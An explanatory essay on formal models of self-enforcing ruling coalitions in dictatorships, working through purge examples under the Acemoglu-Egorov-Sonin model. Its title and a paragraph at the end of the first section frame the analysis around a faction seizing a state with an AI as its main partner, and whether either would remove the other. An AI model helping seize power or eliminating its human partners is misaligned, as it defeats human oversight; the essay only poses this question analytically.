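# Formal models of self-enforcing ruling coalitions in non-democracies, and what they predict for a faction allied with an AI

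## What is a ruling coalition, and why can its members not bind themselves?

A ruling coalition is the group whose combined power keeps a government in office. In a democracy, elections change its membership, and courts and a constitution limit what members can do to one another. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) define a non-democracy as a country whose citizens have no regular opportunity to replace the government by voting. Close to half of humanity lives in such countries, according to Egorov and Sonin (2024).

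Even a powerful dictator needs other people to run the army, the police and the party. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik therefore defines a ruling coalition as the people who support a dictator and who, together with him, have enough power for the regime to survive. For example, when Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, he depended on a coalition that his father had put together from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials. Game theorists use a more general definition, in which a coalition is any non-empty set of players and nobody holds a special office. They try to work out which coalition will rule once the struggle for power is over.

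The members of a ruling coalition have good reason to watch one another. Svolik collected data on the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure, such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish the cause for 303 of them. Insiders, meaning people from the leader's own circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205, or about 68%. Svolik calls all of these cases coups, whether or not soldiers took part. Popular uprisings brought down 32 leaders, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out the ministers and generals whom leaders purged, and those purges matter just as much to a theory of who survives in a ruling group.

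### Bargains without an enforcer

Political economists call a setting weakly institutionalized when no outside authority enforces bargains among the powerful, and force settles their disputes. Svolik treats these as the two conditions that set dictatorship apart from other kinds of politics. Most dictatorships still have a constitution, a legislature and a ruling party with its own rules. But a rule that the politburo must approve a general's dismissal protects the general only if enough armed people would side with the politburo. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, therefore warn against taking formal institutions in a dictatorship at face value. They argue that a theorist who puts a rule into a model also has to explain why anyone able to break it would obey. They cite Svolik's finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships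 between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that about a third involved open violence.

Weak institutions create what economists call a commitment problem: a person would benefit today if others believed his promise, but they know he will have no reason to keep it tomorrow. Business partners solve this problem with a contract, because a court will make a reluctant partner pay. Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* argues that those who hold political power cannot bind their own future actions, because no outside agency has the coercive capacity to hold them to an arrangement. The Coase theorem holds, roughly, that people who can bargain freely and enforce the outcome will settle on an arrangement that leaves no shared gain unused. Acemoglu argued that wasteful policies and institutions are widespread, and that commitment problems are a central reason.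 If the theorem applied to politics, rivals for power could always buy one another off, and this waste would be hard to explain.

A ruling group cannot solve its problem by setting up its own enforcer. Boix and Svolik (2009) explain that most dictators control too few resources to govern alone, so they bring in other powerful figures and promise them a part in ruling. An authority that could guarantee the agreed division of the spoils would have to be able to overrule the dictator, which would make it a check on his power. One can add that a body strong enough to discipline every member of the group would be another contender for rule, and the members would need some protection against it.

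The members of a ruling coalition therefore cannot commit to a division of the spoils, since whoever is stronger next year can reopen the bargain. They also cannot commit to not eliminating one another later. Elimination here means permanently removing someone from the ruling group by killing, jailing or sidelining him, which historians usually call a purge.

The inability to rule out a later purge is the more serious of these problems, because a purge leaves its victim no way to fight back. A minister who has lost part of his income may be able to use his office and followers to make trouble until he gets it back, but a minister in prison has lost those too. The threat of a purge also undermines bargains over money. Suppose one general offers another a larger share of the oil revenue in return for help against a third. The offer is worth little if the first general can get rid of his helper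 afterwards. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, the central difficulty for any group that purges its way to power is that the survivors of one purge cannot credibly promise that there will be no more.

In the models that Gehlbach and colleagues review, autocrats want what democratic politicians want, such as political survival, income from office and policies they believe in. They pursue these aims just as rationally, but with fewer constraints. The models of coalition formation assume the extreme case, in which no commitment of any kind is possible. Real regimes allow some commitment, and how much is partly an empirical question.

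### The tools, in one small example

Game theory is the study of how the choices of rational players combine to produce outcomes, including outcomes that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes, none of the players may have intended. A game consists of a list of players, the moves open to each, and the payoff each receives at every possible ending. Models of ruling coalitions also assign each player a positive number, called power, which represents whatever decides a fight, such as the number of troops a general commands. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers.

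Suppose three generals rule a country together. A has power 3, B has 4 and C has 5, for a total of 12. The winning threshold, usually written α, is the share of the group's total power that some of its members must exceed to eliminate the rest. It is at least one half and below one. Under majority rule, α is exactly one half, so any members who together hold more than 6 of the 12 units can purge the others. A and B together have 7 units, or 58%, so they can eliminate C if they both agree to it, even though C is the strongest of the three.

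The payoffs come from the spoils of office. In the version that Gehlbach and colleagues present, the members who remain after the purges divide the spoils in proportion to their power. If B proposes to A that they purge C, three outcomes matter.

| Who rules in the end | Share of A (power 3) | Share of B (power 4) | Share of C (power 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| A and B | 43% | 57% | 0 |
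| B alone | 0 | 100% | 0 |

If A compares only the first two rows, he accepts, because his share would rise from 25% to 43%. Game theorists call a player myopic if he judges a move by its immediate payoff, and farsighted if he judges it by where the whole chain of later moves will end. A farsighted player uses backward induction, which means starting from the last decision in the game and reasoning back to the first. Here B makes the last decision. Once C is gone, B holds 4 of the group's total power of 7, or 57%. That is above the threshold, so B can eliminate A without anyone's help and raise his own share to 100%. A farsighted A expects this and refuses, because accepting would eventually leave him with nothing instead of 25%.

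B might swear to leave A in place, but the oath would not change the payoffs. Keeping it would mean giving up 43% of the spoils, and no court would punish B for breaking it. If a court could enforce the oath, A could safely join the plot, and C would be eliminated. The lack of enforcement therefore protects C from this plot, even though it puts each of the generals in danger. Determining whether another plot would succeed against one of the three requires a method that checks every possible coalition.

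The solution just found is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing his own plan while the others keep to theirs. It is subgame-perfect if this also holds for the rest of the game from any point onward. The lecture notes *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* call this idea sequential rationality. In the example, B plans to eliminate A if C is ever removed, and A plans to refuse B's proposal. B's plan must be his best choice even at a point the game never reaches, and this requirement excludes empty promises and threats. It also means that a purge can affect events without taking place. Anyone observing the three generals would see a quiet junta and miss that A's fear of B helped keep it quiet. Egorov and Sonin similarly note that revolutions can limit a dictator's choices even when they never break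 out.

The result also depends on the winning threshold. If a purge required more than 60% of the group's power, generals A and B, with 58%, could not remove C. If A and B were ever alone, B would hold 57% of their combined power and could not remove A. A high threshold might describe a country where the defenders have the advantage, or where a purge fails unless a large part of the army joins it.

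The example makes strong assumptions: each member's power is fixed and known to everyone, the stronger side always wins, and the winners lose nothing by a purge. Real conspirators can rarely count on any of this. Egorov and Sonin caution that such games are convenient but should not be mistaken for descriptions of a dictatorship. In their comparison, a game between a dictator and one subordinate captures the structure of a regime about as well as a game between an employer and one agent captures the structure of a firm. Such a model can show which conclusions follow from weak institutions and differences in power alone.

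### Tullock's conjecture

Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice theory (the study of politics with the tools of economics), was the first economist to write about autocracy and the coup d'état, according to Ronald Wintrobe, whom Apolte (2015) quotes in *Gordon Tullock’s Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*. Tullock argued that rational citizens do not revolt, however badly the regime treats them. A better government is a public good, so everyone enjoys it whether or not they helped to bring it about, while taking part in a revolt is dangerous and one ordinary citizen will hardly change its outcome. The people with enough to gain are those who can expect a high post under the next government, and they mostly hold high posts under the present one. Econlib's short biography of Tullock reports his observation that the people who overthrew a government had usually been senior officials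 in it.

Apolte acknowledges that the argument has a weak spot, because crowds do at times appear to overthrow regimes. Some theorists explain this by arguing that each protester's courage depends on how many others he expects to join. Svolik's figures suggest that such cases are a sizeable minority. Uprisings and public pressure together account for the fall of 62 of the 303 leaders in his data, or about a fifth.

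In his 1987 book *Autocracy*, Tullock wrote that a dictator "lives in a state of nature". The phrase goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for the condition of people who have no common power above them and only their own strength and wit to protect them. Most people in a dictatorship live under such a power, the dictator, but he and the officials strong enough to threaten him do not.

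Tullock conjectured that juntas, small groups (typically of military officers) that rule jointly, do not last. He thought the members turn on one another and the group shrinks until one man rules alone. Joseph Stalin's career makes this plausible. Svolik recounts that Stalin took office as first among equals and gathered power until none of his colleagues could threaten him.

In terms of players and powers, Tullock's conjecture is that every ruling group of two or more has some members who are both able and willing to eliminate others. The conjecture is false if there can be a group in which everyone who could carry out a purge has a reason not to. Such a reason might come from foresight, as with General A, who turns down a larger share because he can see what would happen to him next. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model in 2008 that makes it possible to search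 for such groups systematically. In models of this kind, whether the conjecture holds depends a good deal on how far ahead the members look.

The question now also applies to an alliance between a faction and an AI. A faction, meaning a small group that seeks power outside constitutional rules, has so far needed many people to fight and administer for it. AI systems able to do much of that work could let it seize a state with few human allies and the AI as its main partner. No court could enforce agreements between the two either, and it is not obvious whether they could rule together for long or whether one would remove the other.

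## How does the Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model work out who ends up ruling?

Testing Tullock's conjecture requires a method for finding ruling groups that would last. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) provide one in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, which became their 2008 article. They start from a list of players and their powers and work out the ultimate ruling coalition, which is the group that remains when no further elimination will occur.

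Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin work out who ends up ruling in two ways. First, they describe a game of proposals and votes and solve it by backward induction. Second, they write down four general conditions, or axioms, that a sensible answer ought to meet, and prove that only one rule for picking the rulers meets them all. Both methods give the same coalition, which anyone can find with a short calculation.

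### Players and payoffs

Let γᵢ be the power of player i and γ(X) the total power of a coalition X. A player is usually one person. An earlier version of the paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), also allows a player to be a group if the group has clear preferences and can act together.

A subgroup Y of X is winning within X if γ(Y) > α·γ(X), where α is the winning threshold. Much of the theory relies on the fact that any two subgroups that are winning within X have at least one member in common. This follows because α is at least one half, and two subgroups with no common member could not each hold more than half of X's power.

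What a player receives depends only on who rules in the end. Write wᵢ(X) for the payoff to player i when X is the ultimate ruling coalition. Acemoglu and colleagues make three assumptions about it:

1. Every player would rather be in the ruling coalition than outside it. If i belongs to X but not to Y, then wᵢ(X) > wᵢ(Y).
2. Between two coalitions that both include him, a player prefers the one in which he holds the larger share of the power. His own power is the same in both, so this is always the coalition with the smaller total: wᵢ(X) > wᵢ(Y) exactly when γ(X) < γ(Y).
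3. A player outside the ruling coalition does not care who is in it.

Sharing the spoils in proportion to power, as the three generals did, satisfies all three assumptions. Each member i of the ruling coalition X gets γᵢ/γ(X), and everyone outside X gets nothing. The proofs rely only on the three assumptions, not on this formula.

Some evidence from democracies supports proportional sharing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies of coalition governments which found that a party's share of cabinet posts rises in line with its share of the coalition's seats or votes. Political scientists call this pattern Gamson's law, after the sociologist William Gamson, who predicted it in 1961. Because parties in a parliament do not jail one another, the finding supports the assumption for a junta only by analogy.

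The model also assumes that rulers cannot make binding promises. Two rulers with powers 1 and 10 cannot agree to share equally, because their powers determine their payoffs. A strong ruler who fears a purge therefore cannot protect himself by offering to take a smaller share.

The second assumption is the most restrictive of the three. It means that each additional member leaves the others worse off, since he takes a share and adds nothing to the total to be divided. A real dictator might keep a finance minister who doubles the state's revenue, even if he could safely dismiss him, but the model excludes this possibility.

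### The game, step by step

The game begins with all the players in the ruling group. It then runs as follows.

1. A random draw picks one member of the current group as agenda setter.
2. The agenda setter proposes a coalition that should rule from now on. It must consist of members of the current group and include himself. He may also propose the whole current group, which amounts to a proposal to stop the purges.
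3. The members of the proposed coalition vote one after another, in random order. Everyone outside it counts as voting no.
4. The proposal passes if those who voted yes hold more than α of the current group's power. If they approved the whole group, the game ends. If they approved a smaller coalition, that coalition eliminates everyone else and becomes the current group, and the game returns to step 1.
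5. If the proposal fails, another random draw picks a new agenda setter from those who have not yet had a turn. When every member has had a turn and no proposal has passed, the game ends with the current group in place.

The group in place at the end is the ultimate ruling coalition. A player's final payoff is wᵢ of that coalition minus a small amount, ε, for each round of elimination he survived. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret ε as the cost of carrying out a purge or organizing a new coalition. They set ε below half the smallest difference between any two payoffs a player could receive from different ruling coalitions. No player would therefore accept a worse place in government to avoid losing ε once or twice, so ε affects his choice only when he is otherwise indifferent.

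In the model, a player removed from the ruling group never returns. Acemoglu and colleagues adopt this rule to make the model tractable. Because the group can only shrink, the game must end, which backward induction requires. The rule fits execution better than dismissal, since dismissed ministers sometimes come back. Egorov and Sonin describe a variant in which the survivors divide the victim's power in proportion to their own. This may be more realistic where a purged general leaves an army behind. The survivors' relative power stays the same, so the variant does not change who rules.

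Having the players vote in sequence excludes some strange equilibria that were possible in an earlier version of the game, where they voted simultaneously. In the simultaneous game, if everybody expects everybody else to vote no, a single yes changes nothing, so nobody has a reason to cast one. The group can then stay together even if three of its four members would gain from eliminating the fourth and have the power to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that with powers 4, 5, 6 and 8, any of the four possible trios can end up ruling in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so simultaneous voting gives very little basis for predicting who will rule.

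Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin first solved this with a stricter definition of equilibrium, and later by having the players vote in turn. If the last vote is decisive, the last voter will choose the outcome he prefers, and earlier voters can rely on that when they vote.

### Four axioms

Separately from the game, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a rule φ that gives the ultimate ruling coalition. For any group X that might be in power, φ(X) is the set of coalitions that could end up ruling, which normally contains just one. They impose four axioms on φ.

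| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | There is always an answer, and the rulers come from the current group. | φ(X) is not empty, and if Y ∈ φ(X), then Y ⊆ X |
| Power | The rulers are strong enough to eliminate everyone else. | If Y ∈ φ(X), then γ(Y) > α·γ(X) |
| Self-enforcement | Once the rulers are alone in power, they stay together. | If Y ∈ φ(X), then Y ∈ φ(Y) |
| Rationality | Of two coalitions that could take power and keep it, the one with less total power is chosen over the other. | If Y ∈ φ(X), and Z ⊆ X has γ(Z) > α·γ(X) and Z ∈ φ(Z), then Z ∉ φ(X) exactly when γ(Y) < γ(Z) |

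The inclusion axiom means that nobody joins or rejoins the ruling group. The power axiom corresponds to the vote in the game. The theory's central term comes from the self-enforcement axiom. A coalition Y is self-enforcing if Y ∈ φ(Y), meaning Y would stay as it is if it were the current group.

The rationality axiom follows from the payoffs. Suppose that Y and Z are both winning within X and both self-enforcing, and that Y has less total power. Y and Z share at least one member, and by the second payoff assumption the shared members prefer Y to Z. The other members of Y also prefer it, because Z would exclude them. Everyone in Y therefore wants Y, and together they have the power to get it.

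### The procedure for finding the rulers

Taken one at a time, the axioms do not ask for much. Yet Acemoglu and colleagues prove that only one φ satisfies all four. For any group X, first collect the smaller coalitions that could seize power from it and then hold together:

M(X) = all coalitions Z inside X, other than X itself, with γ(Z) > α·γ(X) and Z ∈ φ(Z).

If M(X) contains any coalitions, φ(X) is the one with the least total power. If M(X) is empty, φ(X) is X itself, so nobody is eliminated.

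The procedure is recursive, which means it uses φ to define φ. This isn't circular, because M(X) contains only coalitions smaller than X, so one can start with the smallest groups. A single player is self-enforcing, because nobody else is left in the group. One can then work out the answer for every pair, next for every trio, and so on up to the whole group.

The proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms also works up from smaller groups to larger ones. For a single player, inclusion allows only one answer. Now suppose the answer is settled for all groups smaller than X. By the power and self-enforcement axioms, the rulers of X must be a winning, self-enforcing coalition, and the earlier steps determine which smaller coalitions qualify. If none does, X itself must rule, because inclusion requires an answer. If some do, the rationality axiom selects the least powerful of them and rules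 out X, which has more power. Each step allows only one answer, so any two rules that satisfy the axioms must agree for every group.

A group is therefore self-enforcing if and only if it contains no smaller coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing. Finding one such coalition is enough to show that a junta is unstable, but showing that it is stable requires checking all of its winning subgroups.

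The model may not give a unique answer when different coalitions have equal power. If three players have equal power under majority rule, neither member of a pair holds more than half of the pair's power, so every pair is self-enforcing and φ allows any of the three pairs to rule. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude ties by assuming generic powers, meaning that no two different coalitions have the same total power. This excludes very little, because if the powers came from a continuous random distribution, the chance of an exact tie would be zero.

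### Three juntas worked by hand

In the earlier example of three generals under majority rule, A has power 3, B has 4 and C has 5, so a winning coalition needs more than 6 units. No general has that much alone, so M can contain only pairs. All three pairs are winning, with totals of 7, 8 and 9. But in each pair, the stronger general holds more than half of the pair's power and could remove the other. No pair is self-enforcing, so M is empty and all three generals stay.

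In the earlier example, A refused to join B in a plot against C. The other two possible plots fail for a similar reason. B will not join C against A, because C would then remove B, and A will not join C against B, because C would then remove A.

A fourth general, D, now joins with power 10. The total is 22, so a winning coalition needs more than 11. D is stronger than any two of the others together, but he cannot win alone. In a second country, A has power 2, B has 4, C has 7 and D again has 10. The total there is 23, so a winning coalition needs more than 11.5. Apart from the whole group, the same seven coalitions are winning in both countries.

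| Winning coalition | Powers 3, 4, 5, 10 | Powers 2, 4, 7, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 13, D would remove A | 12, D would remove A |
| B and D | 14, D would remove B | 14, D would remove B |
| C and D | 15, D would remove C | 17, D would remove C |
| A, B and C | **12, self-enforcing** | 13, C would remove A and B |
| A, B and D | 17, D would remove A and B | 16, D would remove A and B |
| A, C and D | 18, D would remove A and C | 19, D would remove A and C |
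| B, C and D | 19, D would remove B and C | **21, self-enforcing** |

In the first country, the only self-enforcing coalition on the list is A, B and C, the trio just shown to be stable. They take power and eliminate D, the strongest man in the country. No one can safely ally with D, because in any group with one or two of the others he would hold more than half the power and could eliminate them. A, B and C don't have this fear of one another, because none of them has more power than the other two combined.

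Suppose the random draw makes D the first agenda setter. If he proposes B, C and D, then B and C see what would follow and vote no, and D's 10 of the 22 units of power are not enough to pass it. A proposal to keep all four also fails, because the others expect something better soon. When A, B or C gets a turn, he proposes A, B and C, and they pass it with 12 units. Under proportional sharing, D's share falls from 45% to zero, while A's rises from 14% to 25%, B's from 18% to 33% and C's from 23% to 42%.

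In the second country D survives, although he is exactly as strong as before and the other three together have only one more unit of power. He survives because their power is distributed differently. C now has 7 units, more than A and B combined, so A and B cannot trust him as a partner against D. But B and C together have 11, just enough to hold D in check. B, C and D can therefore rule together without any of them being able to take over alone, and they eliminate A, the weakest. They do this because their shares are larger without him and they are safe from one another once he is gone, even though he threatens none of them.

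The examples also show what makes a group stable in this model. In the first junta, any two members have enough power to eliminate the third, but they refrain because no pair could hold together afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues generalize this by saying that a coalition is stable when none of its winning subcoalitions is self-enforcing. Distrust inside a smaller group thus protects the members of a larger one. In the first country, A, B and C are a danger to D only because they can trust one another.

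Economists have also found the second half of this pattern outside politics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Bloch, Genicot and Ray on informal risk-sharing, in which stable subgroups threaten the stability of a larger group. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) later extended the idea to other political arrangements in games that continue over time. In these games, an arrangement is stable because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are themselves unstable.

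### Why the game gives the same answer

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for generic powers, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game leaves the same coalition in power, the one φ selects. The game may have several equilibria, but neither the differences between them nor the random order of proposals and votes affects who rules.

A player who expects a proposal to end with his own removal votes no. A proposal therefore passes only if the players who will still be in power at the end form a winning coalition by themselves. This stops D from taking power through a temporary alliance with B, because B would expect to be removed later and vote no.

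Suppose φ selects a coalition K that is smaller than the whole group. K's members prefer it to any other coalition that could win power and keep it. They hold more than α of the power, which leaves less than half for everyone else, so the outsiders cannot pass a plan alone. K's members can block every rival plan by withholding their votes, and they can pass their own because each member has a turn to propose before the round closes. If K is the whole group, no smaller coalition can win power and keep it, and every attempted purge lacks the votes.

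The full proof uses induction on the size of the group and assigns each player a plan. When it is his turn, he proposes the coalition he likes best among those that could win and last. When voting, he rejects a proposal if it would lead to his removal, or if he expects an equally good or better one from someone who has yet to propose. No player can gain by departing from this plan while the others follow it.

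The result that only one coalition can end up ruling depends on the small cost ε. Acemoglu and colleagues show why with an example in which A, B, C and D have powers 2, 4, 7 and 10. A knows that B, C and D will normally eliminate him. Suppose D instead proposes that he and A rule alone. D would remove A next, so A loses his place either way. If purges cost nothing, A is indifferent and might vote yes. D and A would then eliminate B and C, and D would finish as sole ruler. If B or C made the first proposal, B, C and D would rule together. The outcome would therefore depend on who proposed first and how A voted.

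If each round reduces a survivor's payoff by ε, A loses ε by surviving the first purge and then loses everything in the second. He does slightly better by voting no, so D can no longer become sole ruler this way. The mathematics works, but the argument is less convincing as politics, because a doomed minister might back D out of spite towards B and C, or in the faint hope that D will spare him. Either motive would surely outweigh an arbitrarily small loss. The prediction for this country is therefore less secure than the one for the first junta, where no member faces certain removal.

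In the equilibrium, the ultimate ruling coalition takes power after at most one round of elimination, because the players can all foresee the final outcome and move to it directly. A long series of purges would therefore require a change to the game, such as letting members' powers change between purges or having players who do not look ahead.

In an ordinary equilibrium, no player can gain by changing plans alone. This is a weak test for a theory about conspiracies, in which people change their plans together. Acemoglu and colleagues report that for generic powers their equilibria also pass a stricter test, which the economists Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed in 1987. Under this test, no group of players can gain by switching plans together at any point, provided that the group takes into account that some of its members may switch again.

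The game and the axioms give the same answer, which shows that the answer does not depend on one particular procedure for making proposals. But their agreement is only a limited independent check, because Acemoglu and colleagues chose the axioms with the game in mind, and both approaches rely on the same assumptions about power and payoffs.

### What binding agreements would change

Most theories of coalition formation are about who will agree with whom, and assume that a group can make its members keep an agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues drop that assumption, but an extension in their earlier paper restores it by letting some players form a permanent party before the game begins. The party then acts as a single player with the combined power of its members.

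Acemoglu and colleagues find that the party that forms is always the minimal winning coalition, meaning the winning coalition with the least total power. The political scientist William Riker's 1962 theory suggests the same result when members can pay one another freely. Enforcement changes the outcome in two of the three countries above.

| Powers of A, B, C and D | Rulers without enforcement | Rulers if parties are binding |
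|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 (no D) | A, B and C | A and B |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | B, C and D | A and D |

In the first country, C loses his place if promises can be enforced, because A can then safely join B's plot. In the second, the minimal winning coalition already holds together without a contract, so enforcement changes nothing. In the third, the lack of a court hurts both the weakest man, A, and the strongest, D. B and C are in power only because nobody can believe a promise from D to spare A. If D could bind himself to that promise, he and A would rule with 12 of the 23 units. Under proportional sharing, A would then have 17% instead of nothing, and D would have 83% instead of 48%.

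Another difference is how the spoils are divided. Suppose the three generals could sign enforceable contracts for any division. A and B might agree to take half each. C could then offer A 60% and keep 40% for himself, B could reply by offering C half, and so on. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by cutting out the third general. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members, and here it is empty.

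Acemoglu and colleagues found a way to use the core without enforceable contracts. In their version, a winning coalition can introduce a new division only if it would survive among the people who are to share it. Suppose that B, with power 4, and C, with power 5, want to cut out A and take four-ninths and five-ninths. Between the two of them, C has the majority and can take everything, so that division is not available. The only available division gives B nothing, so he will not support it. The only division in the core is the one in proportion to the powers of all three generals. For generic powers, the rulers in the core of this game are always the ones φ selects. This is a third way to reach the same result, and it shows that when coalitions have to enforce their own bargains, they have fewer to choose from and the endless counteroffers stop.

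The model also differs from much of the literature in how a coalition affects outsiders. Acemoglu and colleagues note that earlier work concentrates on cases where outsiders benefit when others cooperate, which tempts people to benefit without joining. When several countries agree to catch fewer fish, for instance, a country that did not sign has more fish to catch. In a struggle for power, nobody wants to be an outsider, because the winners take everything outsiders have.

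Finally, eliminated players in the 2008 model cannot return, and payoffs come only at the end. A therefore cannot help B against C and then count on a chance to repair the mistake. If losers could come back, A would fear B less, and that fear would protect C less. By contrast, Ray and Vohra (2015), in *Coalition Formation*, survey theories in which players form coalitions, may later disband and regroup, and receive payoffs throughout. Egorov and Sonin see a similar contrast with democratic politics, where a party that leaves one government can join the next.

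## What does the model predict about the size and membership of the ruling group?

All three countries worked out above ended up with three rulers. This is partly a coincidence, because the model also allows stable groups of four, five or fifteen. But three is the smallest number of people who can share power under majority rule without an exact tie, and the same reasons determine which larger groups can last.

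### Groups of near equals

Suppose the members of a group differ only slightly in power and majority rule applies. A single ruler is safe, a pair breaks up because one member is slightly stronger, and a trio holds together for the same reason as the generals with powers 3, 4 and 5.

In a group of four, a trio has about three-quarters of the power. Since a trio can hold together, it removes the fourth member. Groups of five and six are unstable for the same reason, because even in a group of six the three strongest members have slightly more than half the power. Seven is the first size at which no trio has a majority. Four, five or six of the seven members would have a majority, but they could not hold together afterwards, so all seven stay. The same reasoning gives stable groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 members, where each size is twice the previous one plus one.

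The 2008 article gives a formula for any winning threshold α. If k is a stable size, the next one is

⌊k/α⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means the integer part of a number. The formula follows from the same reasoning. In a group of n near equals, k members hold about k/n of the power, and this exceeds α as long as n is below k/α. The next stable group is the smallest one in which k members can no longer eliminate the rest. With a threshold of two-thirds, the calculation runs as follows.

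| Stable size k | k divided by 2/3 | Next stable size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 11 |

The second row shows why small differences in power matter. If three people were equally powerful, any two of them would hold exactly two-thirds of the power, which does not exceed the threshold. If their power differs slightly, the strongest two hold a little more than two-thirds and can remove the weakest.

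A group whose size isn't stable shrinks to the largest stable size below it. Under majority rule, a group of ten near equals shrinks to seven, and so does a group of fourteen. Often the strongest members are eliminated. For example, if five generals have powers 100, 101, 103, 107 and 115, any three of them have a majority and could form a stable coalition, so the three with the least power (100, 101 and 103) take over and eliminate the two strongest.

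Acemoglu and colleagues predict from this reasoning that, in real regimes, three-person juntas and councils should be more common than two-person ones. A trio can rule together if its strongest member has less power than the other two combined, so its members need not be very evenly matched. Generals with powers 3, 4 and 5 meet this condition. A group of seven must meet a stricter one, because its three strongest members together must have less power than the other four.

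### Unequal powers

When members' powers can differ a lot, majority rule allows stable groups of every size except two. One way to build a stable group is to start with an unstable one and add a newcomer who has less power than the existing members combined, but more than they would have if any one of them were missing.

For example, generals with powers 2, 4 and 7 are unstable, because the one with power 7 is stronger than the other two combined. Suppose a fourth general with power 12 joins them. He cannot win alone, because the others have a total power of 13. But he would dominate any smaller group that included him, so nobody will join him in a purge. The other three could eliminate him, but the general with power 7 would then eliminate his two partners. All four therefore stay. A group of any size from two upwards is unstable if one member has more than half of the power, so adding a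 suitable newcomer can produce a stable group of any size from three upwards.

The earlier example, with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, differs only in the strength of the fourth general, D. When D had power 10, B and C could hold him in check with their combined 11 units, and the three of them eliminated A. When D has 12, B and C also need A's 2 units, so A survives despite being the weakest. D's extra strength doesn't help him, because his share under proportional division is about 48% in both cases.

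Egorov and Sonin give a similar five-member example. A group whose members have powers 3, 4, 5 and 10 is unstable, but adding a member with power 20 makes it stable. They point out that the group's stability does not require a dominant leader who punishes members who deviate.

### Small shifts in power and changes of membership

The model's predictions are robust to small changes in power. Every step of the recursive procedure compares one group's total power with a fraction of another's. If there are no exact ties, a small enough change in anyone's power, or in the threshold, doesn't alter the result of any comparison. How small the change must be depends on the country. If A, B, C and D have powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the outcome changes once D gains more than one unit.

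By contrast, under majority rule, adding one person to a stable group or removing one from it always makes it unstable. Merging two separate stable groups produces an unstable one, because one of the two has more than half of the combined power and can expel the other. A single person counts as a stable group, so adding a newcomer is a merger of this kind. Removing a member also leaves an unstable group, because if the remaining members were stable on their own, the original group would have been a merger of two stable groups and therefore unstable.

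The outcome after the group becomes unstable depends on who joins or leaves. Suppose a newcomer joins A, B and C, who have powers 3, 4 and 5.

| Newcomer's power | Final rulers | Who loses his place |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, B and C | The newcomer |
| Between 1 and 5 | A, B and the newcomer | C |
| Between 5 and 12 | A, B and C | The newcomer |
| Above 12 | The newcomer alone | A, B and C |

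A very weak newcomer makes no difference to the others. A newcomer with a power of 2 or 3 threatens C, because he and A together outweigh B. The newcomer, A and B could then form a stable alternative to the old junta, and A and B would get larger shares because the new coalition has less total power.

Departures can have much greater effects. Egorov and Sonin describe the struggle to succeed Stalin using a group whose members have powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. If the strongest member dies, the three weakest eliminate the one with power 10. If any of the other four dies, even the weakest, the strongest takes over alone, because those four started with a combined power of 22 and the remaining three have at most 19, less than his 20.

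The fragility result applies to majority rule. Under a two-thirds threshold, for instance, a single ruler can take in a partner of similar strength and both can stay. But a higher threshold does not always protect existing members. At 60%, the generals with powers 4 and 5 can trust each other and will eliminate the one with power 3, who was safe under majority rule.

The model also assumes that nobody anticipates deaths or arrivals. Real members of a junta know that an ailing colleague will die, and they may act beforehand. The result therefore describes what would follow each change of membership if nobody had prepared for it.

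### When more power hurts

The newcomer in the table would be better off with a power of 4 than with a power of 10. An example in the 2008 article shows how an established member can lose his place by becoming stronger. Five players have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21 under majority rule. The winning, self-enforcing coalition with the least total power consists of the players with 2, 20 and 21. The weakest player matters because he and the player with 20 have a combined power of 22, just enough to restrain the player with 21.

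If the strongest player's power rises from 21 to 40, these two can no longer restrain him. No other pair can either, because any two of the other players have at most 35 units between them. The players with 10, 15 and 20 now have 45 of the 87 units, a narrow majority, and none of them can dominate the other two. They take power and eliminate him. Increasing his power further changes the outcome twice more.

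| Power of the strongest player | Final rulers | His share under proportional division |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Players with 2, 20 and 21 | 49% |
| 40 | Players with 10, 15 and 20 | 0 |
| 44 | All five | 48% |
| 50 | He alone | 100% |

When he has 44 units of power, the total is 91, and the trio with 45 units no longer has a majority. All four of the other members together would have one, but the trio would then expel the fourth, so everyone stays. Above 47 units, he has more power than the other four combined.

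In general, the strongest player loses his place whenever the least powerful coalition that can win and hold together does not include him. This is easy to check when he has less power than all the others combined, but more than they would have if any one of them were missing. The others then unite to eliminate him if they can hold together afterwards, as the generals with 3, 4 and 5 can after removing the one with 10. Otherwise everyone stays, as with 2, 4 and 7 against 12.

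A player with 40 units would gain by giving up 19 of them. The loss would have to be irreversible, because the others would otherwise expect him to rearm once they had let him into the ruling group. The model does not include this choice.

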